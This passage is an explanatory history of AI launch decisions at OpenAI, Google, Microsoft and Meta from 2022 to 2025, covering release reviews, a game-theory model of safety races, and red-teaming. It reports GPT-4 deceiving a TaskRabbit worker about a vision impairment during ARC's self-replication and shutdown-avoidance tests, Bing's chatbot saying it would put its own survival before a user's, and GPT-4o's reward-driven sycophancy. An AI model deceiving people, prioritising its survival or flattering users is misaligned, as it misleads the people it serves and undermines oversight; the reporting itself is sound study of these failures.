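The "research preview" label affected the internal review too. Agarwal said that the team did not consider ChatGPT a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already available to developers. ChatGPT gave unwanted answers in tests, but GPT-3.5 gave the same kinds, so for a research preview the risk "felt fine". Schulman's biggest concern was factual accuracy. The team decided that ChatGPT would be good enough if it was more accurate and safer than InstructGPT and other available models, and its limited tests suggested that it was.

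A flawed chatbot could meet OpenAI's standard as long as earlier models were worse. Google had judged LaMDA by its AI principles and compared the model's answers with human ones. The two companies could therefore have reached opposite decisions about the same model.

OpenAI tested ChatGPT before launch. Heaven wrote that the team prepared for this release much as it had for earlier ones, but Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, described extra sessions in which "everybody at OpenAI" tried to make the model misbehave. Outside groups also tried. Leike cannot have meant "everybody" literally, because Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch (quoted in Willison, 2023).

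Comparing ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 let the reviewers judge whether a typical answer had become more dangerous, but not how many more harmful answers there would be once far more people were asking questions. Agarwal later said that known problems had become critical because of ChatGPT's popularity. Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics.

### Why the forecasts were too low

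Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to Hao and Warzel. Brockman announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days.

The Verge describes a poll on the company's Slack in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. Someone did guess a million, which colleagues called wildly optimistic. The betting pool and the poll may have been separate, or one account may have left out a guess. Altman now says he expected ChatGPT to do well, but in January 2023 he said he would have expected about a tenth of the attention it received.

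Brockman failed to see that people would love GPT-3.5, which he called "my prediction error". One reason was that OpenAI's staff compared the chatbot with GPT-4, a better model that nobody outside the company could use, while most of the public had never tried anything like ChatGPT.

The staff also had sensible evidence for a low forecast. Comparable models had been available to developers for almost a year without causing a sensation, and ChatGPT did little better on standard tests than they did. In the InstructGPT project, contractors classified only 8.4% of customers' prompts as chat. A chatbot that OpenAI demonstrated at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 attracted almost no interest.

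But those customers had come to OpenAI as developers, so their habits were weak evidence of everyone else's. Schulman thought ChatGPT became popular because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and because it might have crossed a threshold by making up slightly fewer things. If so, a small technical improvement could have brought in many people who would have given up on the older models.

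He also noticed that people showed each other how to use it, an effect that a private test with a few dozen people could hardly measure. A small error in estimating this effect can lead to a large error in forecasting the number of users. If a hypothetical service starts with 1,000 users and each user brings in 1.5 new ones every day, it has about 98,000 users after five days. If each brings in three a day instead, it has just over a million, about ten times as many.

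Even after several weeks of ChatGPT's growth, Altman still told the staff Christmas party that the excitement would die down, as the host of OpenAI's podcast remembered it.

The low forecasts probably made the launch easier to approve, since OpenAI's shortage of GPUs would matter less with only 50,000 users. Turley told The Verge that if he had known how big ChatGPT would be, he would not have wanted to release it just before a winter holiday. A more accurate forecast might therefore have delayed the release. After the launch, OpenAI ran out of GPUs and database connections, and its login system could not keep up. Altman thinks that GPT-4 would have attracted even more people, and that launching with a weaker model helped the company cope by limiting demand.

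### What the board knew

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, but other directors did not know the launch was coming. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. This led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) covered her testimony live in May 2026, when jurors in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI heard her recorded deposition.

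Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported that Toner presented the launch as part of a pattern of secrecy. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director in 2022, testified that the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. She said it was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally.

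Toner and Zilis agreed on the central fact, though both had reasons to be critical. Toner had helped to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and Musk's lawyers had called Zilis as a witness and were representing her. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But Musk could have lost even if everything Toner said about the launch was true.

The research-preview label suggests that Altman may have seen ChatGPT as a new interface for a model that was already available, and so may not have thought the board needed to hear about it. This explanation is more innocent than secrecy, but it would account for one omission better than for the pattern Toner described. It is also hard to reconcile with Lightcap's memory that the executives had considered the question important enough for a whole meeting.

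## How Google, Microsoft and Meta responded to ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

Google's executives first responded to ChatGPT by defending their caution. On 5 December 2022, five days after the launch, James Manyika, Google's senior vice-president of technology and society, spoke at a Fortune conference about AI's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*). Jeff Dean, who warned of reputational risk at an all-hands meeting that month, also said there that Google wanted to put language models into more prominent products, but that it was "super important we get this right" (The Independent, *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*). Pichai told the same meeting that 2023 would be a "point of inflection" for AI in conversation and search (quoted in Slashdot, 2022, *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could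 Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*).

### Google's code red

Before the end of December 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red", an internal emergency order to move staff and compute to meet a competitor's threat. Pichai asked Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to help review its AI strategy. The company planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. The team building a rival to ChatGPT had 100 days, according to Quartz, which drew on Wired's interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president who worked on the chatbot, said the company asked for "quality over speed, but fast".

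Google also lowered its standard for release. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished by Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. The employees said Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment", much as OpenAI had called ChatGPT a research preview.

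In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group upholding Google's AI principles that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. Products would still need 100% for child safety, but for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she said "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. Google's leaders had earlier refused even a limited release of Meena because it fell short on safety and fairness.

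### Bard's announcement and the fall in Alphabet's shares

In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. Fortune (2023), citing CNBC, reported that by the end of the month one of Google's AI teams had received an internal memo with instructions to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". A spokesperson said only that Google was testing its technology internally and looked forward to sharing more soon.

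Pichai announced Bard, which ran on a much smaller version of LaMDA, on 6 February. Google gave it first to "trusted testers" and planned a public release "in the coming weeks", according to *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023). The announcement came one day before Microsoft planned to show its own chatbot, as Search Engine Land noted in *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. Pichai later gave staff a different reason for the timing. He said word could leak once people outside Google began testing Bard and the company wanted to describe the product first, although Google had also chosen when to start those tests.

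Google's promotional material showed Bard suggesting discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope that a parent could describe to a nine-year-old. Bard said that Webb had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers had photographed one with another telescope in 2004, 17 years before Webb's launch. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell that day. Bouchard puts the one-day fall at 7.7%, worth about $100 billion, while Elias (2023), in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*, reports a drop of almost 9% after the announcement.

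The loss was about ten times what a public failure cost an established firm in the invented example of release timing. But the advertisement's mistake about the telescope probably did not cause all of it. Elias linked the fall to investors' concern that conversational answers could displace Google's search engine, and Microsoft had shown its rival product the day before. The mistake was alarming partly because it suggested that Google might be losing.

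Google employees called the presentation "rushed" and "botched". Executives asked all staff to spend a few hours testing Bard and rewriting its wrong answers. At an all-hands meeting on 2 March, an employee asked why Google wanted to use language models first for search, where people need true information, when they were good at sounding human but not at getting facts right. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, replied that "Bard is not search". He presented it as a creative companion, but admitted Google could not stop people from using it to search. In February, Google had said it would bring its latest AI to its products "starting with Search". Krawczyk's description set a lower standard of accuracy, which Bard was more likely to meet.

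### Staff warnings before the March release

Employees had tested Bard and found serious faults, according to Bloomberg's investigation. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed.

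In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled the team members, according to people familiar with the matter. On 21 March Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain, with a waiting list and the label "experiment".

Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards, disclaimers and continued training. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees told Bloomberg the safety checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

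These accounts differ on who made the decision, but in both, Google launched Bard after its reviewers objected. The reviewers had little formal power. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products, and others said managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way. The critics' examples cannot show how often Bard gave dangerous advice, and employees who were unhappy with the launch had more reason to talk to reporters. Even so, in 16 weeks Google had gone from refusing to release LaMDA to releasing a chatbot built on it.

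Pichai described the change more favourably in October 2025. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes him as saying that Google would otherwise have launched its chatbot perhaps "a few months down the line", and that ChatGPT excited him because "the window had shifted". Users were willing to try a chatbot that made mistakes, but investors were less forgiving of Google. Failure could therefore still hurt the company, but ChatGPT had made waiting look worse.

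### One lab instead of two

Google took longer to change how it built models. At the March all-hands meeting, Dean said the company had "two of the best AI research teams in the world". On 20 April, seven weeks later, Pichai announced that Google would merge them. Demis Hassabis would run the combined lab, Google DeepMind, and Dean would become Google's chief scientist.

Pichai said that combining Brain and DeepMind into "one focused team, backed by the computational resources of Google" would speed up progress (Alba and Love, 2023). Hassabis (2023) called the new lab "a single, focused unit" in his message to staff. The merger was meant to fix the fragmentation that Dean had complained about in his memo. The Next Web noted that the two labs had also become rivals. A single chief executive could now choose one model and assign both labs' researchers to it.

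The merger also ended DeepMind's hopes of leaving Google, which had let the two labs work separately for nine years. ChatGPT probably made that separation look like a much bigger disadvantage. Pichai told Cheeky Pint in 2026 that Google had been "behind in terms of frontier LLM models" at the time but already had the research teams, chips and data centres it needed to catch up.

Google DeepMind launched its first Gemini models on 6 December 2023, more than a year after ChatGPT. Bouchard describes the merger that formed Google DeepMind as a painful collision between London's academic culture and California's product culture, but argues that none of Gemini's later successes would have been possible without it. Nobody can test that claim, but it fits the earlier record, when Google had plenty of chips but no single programme. The code red could speed up Bard because LaMDA already existed, whereas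 a new frontier model required a reorganisation and a large training run.

### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft had much less to lose in search. Its search engine, Bing, had about 3% of the world market, and the company told investors that each additional percentage point of the search advertising market would bring in $2 billion in revenue. A chatbot that reduced clicks on search advertisements would mostly hurt Google. At the launch on 7 February 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "The race starts today", and in an interview he said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

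The new Bing combined web search with a chatbot based on an OpenAI model more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT. Microsoft confirmed in March that this was GPT-4. Microsoft's demonstration also contained mistakes. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, found that the chatbot had misreported figures from the financial results of Gap, the clothing company. Microsoft's shares did not fall nearly as far as Alphabet's, perhaps because few people had relied on Bing for accurate answers and investors saw the product as a threat to Google.

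Microsoft had received warnings about its chatbot's behavior. It had been testing the chatbot, codenamed Sydney, in India since late 2020, first with older models and later also with an early version of GPT-4. In November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude. In the exchange the user posted, when the user threatened to report the chatbot, it wrote that nobody would listen. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without more training, because it might give inaccurate or bizarre answers.

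Within days of the launch, people with early access were publishing hostile replies from the chatbot. It insisted to one user that the year was 2022 and called the user unreasonable for disagreeing. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its confidential instructions, that it would put its survival before his. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, it wrote about wanting to break its rules, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

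Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Millions of people will try conversations that no tester thought of, but a member of the public had posted on Microsoft's forum about the hostility more than two months before the launch. Microsoft may have missed one complaint among many, or treated it as a fault of a model it was about to replace.

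On 15 February Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies in a tone the company did not intend. A language model takes the conversation so far as part of its input, so each strange reply makes another one more likely. Two days later Microsoft limited users to 50 questions a day and five per session, after which they had to start a new conversation. It said only about 1% of conversations contained more than 50 messages. On 21 February it raised the limits to 60 questions a day and six per session, and relaxed them further over the following months.

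Microsoft could limit the length of Bing conversations quickly and cheaply because it did not have to retrain the model. The limits addressed the chatbot's drift in long conversations, but not false statements in short ones. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, but it kept Bing's chatbot running in 2023 because it was now trying to beat its competitors and most people were using the chatbot without incident.

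### Galactica and LLaMA at Meta

On 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta put a language model called Galactica online. It had 120 billion parameters and was trained on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works. Meta advertised it as a tool that could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopaedia articles. Users soon got it to write an article on the history of bears in space and fake papers attributed to real scientists. Scientists objected that it presented falsehoods in the style of authoritative research. Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November, though people could still download the model.

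Galactica and ChatGPT both invented facts, but Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for science, where an invented citation can ruin the work, while OpenAI had called ChatGPT an experiment. The two companies' reputations also differed. In January 2023 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that ChatGPT was not particularly innovative and that Google and Meta both had a lot to lose by releasing systems that invented facts. His explanation matches Dean's, though LeCun was also defending his employer after Galactica's failed release.

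On 24 February 2023, Meta announced its next models, the LLaMA family, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered them for non-commercial research to applicants it approved one by one, and released no public chatbot that could embarrass the company. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests despite being less than a tenth of its size. It had trained that version on a trillion tokens, about 77 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Training a larger model on fewer tokens could have reached the same loss with less compute, but the smaller model was cheaper for others to run.

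About a week later, someone posted a link to the models on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta could not recall the copies. It said some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it continued to share LLaMA with researchers. In March a group at Stanford University spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest version to follow instructions.

In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, its best language model, for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially. Eight months earlier it had withdrawn a demonstration after two days. ChatGPT explains only part of this change. Meta said it trained LLaMA between December 2022 and February 2023, so its researchers had probably planned the models before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be. But in late February Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, created a new group to build generative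 AI products. Meta did not sell access to models, so a free one threatened OpenAI's business more than its own. The leak had also done Meta little harm, which made an open release easier to defend inside the company.

### A model of a race that sacrifices safety

Nine years before ChatGPT, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used game theory to work out how much safety competing AI teams would give up to finish first. In its model, each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

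A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters more to the result than cutting corners.

In one example, two teams have µ = 2 and e = 1. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. Armstrong and colleagues calculated how the teams would behave if each made its best reply to the other, depending on what they know.

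| What the teams know | Safety A chooses | Risk of disaster when A wins | Average risk over all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 0.75 | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.3 | 70% | 42% |

Team A wins every time. When neither team knows anything, reducing safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/µ, and each such gain is worth e × s. It also adds a risk of x/n that the team wins and causes a disaster, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the added risk balance at:

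s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With the figures above, s is 2 ÷ 2, or 1.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of s = c ÷ (e × n − e + 1), which is c ÷ 2 here. A strong team takes fewer risks than a weak one because it expects to win anyway. When the teams know both capabilities, A's safety level depends on its lead, and s = (1.5 − 1.2) ÷ e = 0.3. If A were any safer, B could overtake it by dropping its own precautions, and B would accept almost any risk to avoid losing.

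Knowing each other's capabilities therefore raises the danger when two teams are close. If B's capability were only 0.3, A would have a lead of 1.2 and could be completely safe, but if A knew only its own capability, it would still run a 25% risk. Averaged over all possible capabilities, this knowledge increases the risk in this example, because the added danger in close races exceeds the reduced danger in uneven ones. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when they knew no one's capabilities, including their own, but that when µ and e are both low, knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own. More competitors usually raise the risk. With these figures, five teams that know nothing would each choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60% risk of disaster.

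### How well the model fits Google

Google's lower standard for fairness and its decision to launch over reviewers' objections look like the reduction in s that the model predicts. But Google was surprised by how many people wanted a chatbot, not by how good OpenAI's technology was. Developers had been using similar OpenAI models for months, and Pichai and Dean told staff that Google had comparable abilities.

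"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between AI teams but has no variable for public demand. The nearest equivalent is a rise in enmity (e), which measures how bad a team considers a rival's win, because a team loses more to a successful rival when the market is larger. Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and µ, the importance of capability relative to safety, is 1. If e rises from 0.5 to 1, the safety level that each team chooses falls from 1, which means no risk of disaster, to 0.5, which means an even chance of one. Google could therefore have become less cautious without learning anything new about OpenAI's capability.

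A change in e doesn't account for the public's greater tolerance. In the model, a disaster is always worth 0, but ChatGPT may have lowered users' expectations of chatbots and so made a poor answer less damaging. Bloomberg's investigation supports both explanations. Gennai suggested compromises to speed up releases, which fits a race, and the executives' faith in the word "experiment" fits a belief that the public had become more forgiving.

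The stakes also differ, because Armstrong and colleagues were considering a race to transformative AI that only one team could win, and a disaster that would be equally bad for everyone. Bard's error hurt mainly Google, and the company could try again. Coming second in 2022 did not shut Google out of the market. By May 2026 its Gemini chatbot had 900 million regular users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Google also merged Brain and DeepMind to compete harder, whereas Armstrong and colleagues had recommended mergers to reduce the number of competitors.

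OpenAI's rush to launch ChatGPT better illustrates the danger of knowing about rivals. Anthropic had kept its capability largely private, which is safer in the model when enmity is high. But if the anonymous accounts of November 2022 are right, rumours of Anthropic's chatbot were enough to make OpenAI hurry.

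## How OpenAI's release reviews fared under commercial pressure, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI prepared ChatGPT's launch in about two weeks, but it held back GPT-4, a stronger model, for seven months, from the end of training in August 2022 until 14 March 2023. Later models reportedly got much less time before release.

More time does not fix every problem with a release review. The tests may miss a fault, the threshold for holding a review or stopping a launch may be too high or too low, or the people who want to stop a launch may lack the authority to do so.

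### GPT-4's testing

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 and look for faults, a practice called red teaming. More than 50 took part, from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and education. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, says that GPT-4 sometimes saved testers several hours compared with a search engine on questions about unconventional weapons, with no loss of accuracy. But they could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers contained more errors. One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature and checking suppliers' catalogues. GPT-4 started from a leukaemia drug and found similar chemicals for sale, and the tester received one at home.

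The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could make money, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. In one task, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, who asked whether it was a robot. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. GPT-4 still failed to survive by itself. However, ARC could not fine-tune the versions it tested, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the released version and to fine-tune it.

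OpenAI used the testers' findings to retrain GPT-4. The released version was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content, though OpenAI still called its models "quite brittle". Staff tested the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release. Fortune (2023) reported that by then an early version had been answering Bing's users for a month.

OpenAI also gave competition as a reason for waiting. It said it spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4 partly because it feared that a race between labs would lower safety standards. It asked forecasters with good track records how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, as would a quieter launch. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 anyway, describing the decision as a balance between reducing risk, allowing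 good uses and learning from the release.

Executives made that decision on their own judgement rather than against a fixed standard. According to a summary on Gwern's website, one outside tester noticed that the board overseeing them had not tried GPT-4 before its early release and did not know that users could get around its safeguards. GPT-4 is therefore a good baseline for how long and how widely OpenAI once tested its models, but a weaker one for how it decided to release them.

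### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint body for release decisions, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the companies established the board's procedures in 2021. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, with evidence from adversarial tests and sometimes from outside evaluators. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately, because it could add safeguards there that the model lacked.

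The companies put GPT-4 through this process, but in 2022 Microsoft tested an early version on Bing users in India before the board had approved it. When the Bing chatbot's strange behaviour became news in February 2023, Microsoft told Semafor about its Indian tests of "earlier models" but left out GPT-4. Microsoft later denied the GPT-4 test, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out, according to a letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024).

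It is less clear what OpenAI's leaders knew. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a 2026 New Yorker investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. But according to the same summary, Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, so Altman may not have known about it.

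Altman's other statements to the directors are harder to excuse. *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey wrote that in winter 2022 Altman told them the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, Helen Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

OpenAI and Microsoft both accepted that GPT-4 needed a review, but Microsoft started a test in India without waiting for the board's judgment. It could do so because it had the model and ran the search engine, and the board lacked the power to enforce its own procedure. Giving the board better test results to judge would not have helped. Microsoft apparently suffered little for going ahead, and Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

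### What witnesses told the court

In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, cited the India test in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI as an example of the company's drift from research towards products. She conceded that the model had posed no huge risk, but argued that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". OpenAI's lawyers also got her to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*).

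Given Campbell's concession, the India case is good evidence that a partner broke an agreed rule, but not that anyone was in danger. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, made a similar argument about precedent, testifying that a board could not accept a skipped review even if the model turned out to be safe. The argument has some force, because a company that reviews only the models it already considers dangerous will miss the ones it has wrongly judged safe.

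Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described a second case in a recorded deposition. Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need review by the Deployment Safety Board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. When asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". To be safe, she made sure that the board reviewed the model (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

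Musk's lawyer Steven Molo identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, an improved version of GPT-4, and contended that Altman had released it without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra's coverage of the hearing. If Molo and Murati meant the same model, her testimony contradicts his account. She is the better source, since she was involved and under oath. Murati now runs a competing company, which gives her a reason to criticise Altman, but she also criticised the directors who fired him. She could not know whether Altman had lied or misunderstood his lawyers.

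The trouble in this case began because it was unclear whether an upgrade to a model the board had already reviewed needed another review, which made a claimed exemption believable. The safeguard worked because a senior executive doubted the chief executive's claim and checked it. A more junior employee might have taken his word.

OpenAI's nonprofit directors had more formal power than anyone else, but they depended on Altman for information. McCauley testified that they did not have "a high degree of confidence" in what the company told them. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had misinformed them about safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024). He had also not told them about ChatGPT's launch. The directors fired him in November 2023, but they could not make the decision last because employees, who were about to sell some of their shares, sided with him, and Microsoft, the main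 investor, worked to bring him back. He returned within days, and the directors who opposed him stepped down.

In OpenAI's defence, Altman rejected the claim that the company and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity", and argued that only a for-profit structure could raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI also argued that Musk had been content with a for-profit company when he expected to control it, and that he was now trying to undermine a competitor. Even if both arguments are right, they don't settle whether Altman had misdescribed an exemption.

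On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jury did not rule on the merits of his case (Fortune, 2026).

### GPT-4o and the shrinking test period

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could handle speech and images as well as text. Two months later the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. In that report, which Warren and Trahan's letter quotes, a former employee described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

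OpenAI told the *Post* that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which OpenAI published months after the launch, names dozens of outside testers. Evidently more people examined the model than the account of a single week of testing suggests, but the card does not include when they started or how long they had.

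In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

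Time matters most for rare faults. Suppose a dangerous fault appears in one conversation out of 10,000, and testers hold 2,000 separate conversations a week. The chance that they miss it after n conversations is:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

The chance of missing such a fault is 82% after one week of testing and less than 1% after six months. Automation could close this gap, because a computer can run six months' worth of conversations in a few days. OpenAI's reply is therefore reasonable for faults that it already knows how to recognise. It is weaker for the kind of fault that took GPT-4's testers two months to find, because someone has to think of a danger before a computer can count how often it occurs.

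Even if the report of the launch party is right, the tests may not have been a formality, because companies can postpone a planned launch. But setting a date creates a different problem. A tester who finds something worrying then has to persuade executives to disrupt everyone else's plans, and a vague worry is unlikely to persuade them. Too little is publicly known about GPT-4o's review to say whether any tester was in that position, but some of OpenAI's testers were a year later.

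### The update that flattered people

By April 2025 about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and OpenAI had updated GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness several times. On 24 April it began to release another update. Users soon found that the model was sycophantic. It praised poor ideas, agreed with almost anything, and could encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. Labs rarely publish such detailed accounts of release decisions they regret.

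As with InstructGPT, OpenAI trained each update to write answers that earned high scores. The scores measured qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

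An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up. Let w be the weight on users' approval:

total score = (1 − w) × main score + w × approval score

| Answer | Main score | Approval score | Total if w = 0.12 | Total if w = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as w is below one third. If three changes each add 0.12 to w, any one of them alone leaves the honest answer well ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead, and training then makes flattery more common.

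Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the update with those of people using the old version. The users with the update seemed to like it. But the comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ratings. Because the test measured whether people liked the answers, it was badly suited to detecting an overly agreeable model.

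The expert testers came closest to catching the fault. These staff talked to each new model to get a feel for it, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. In a footnote to its 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI had warned that models tend to repeat a user's preferred answer and that this tendency can worsen with scale.

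Executives had good results from automated tests and A/B tests, and they launched despite the unease of experts who had tried the model. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving the test results more weight than the experts' "vibe checks". That criticism is fair, though the mistake is easier to see afterwards. Experts who talk to every new model will often find something slightly odd about it, and a company that stopped each time would release very little.

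The reversal took less than a week.

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began the release |
| Friday 25 | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI's reviewers had the authority to stop this launch, but none of their tests measured sycophancy, and the threshold for blocking a release was also at fault. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered deliberate misuse. OpenAI used its tests for faults such as hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

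Under its new rule, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first. The rule gives weight to the kind of warning that executives had overridden in April. But OpenAI's leaders still decide whether a warning is serious enough to block a launch, and they will be under the same pressure to ship.

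### GPT-4o's removal and return

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the old model, and others missed its warmth and described the change as losing a friend. The next day Altman promised to let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. He later called the sudden removal a mistake.

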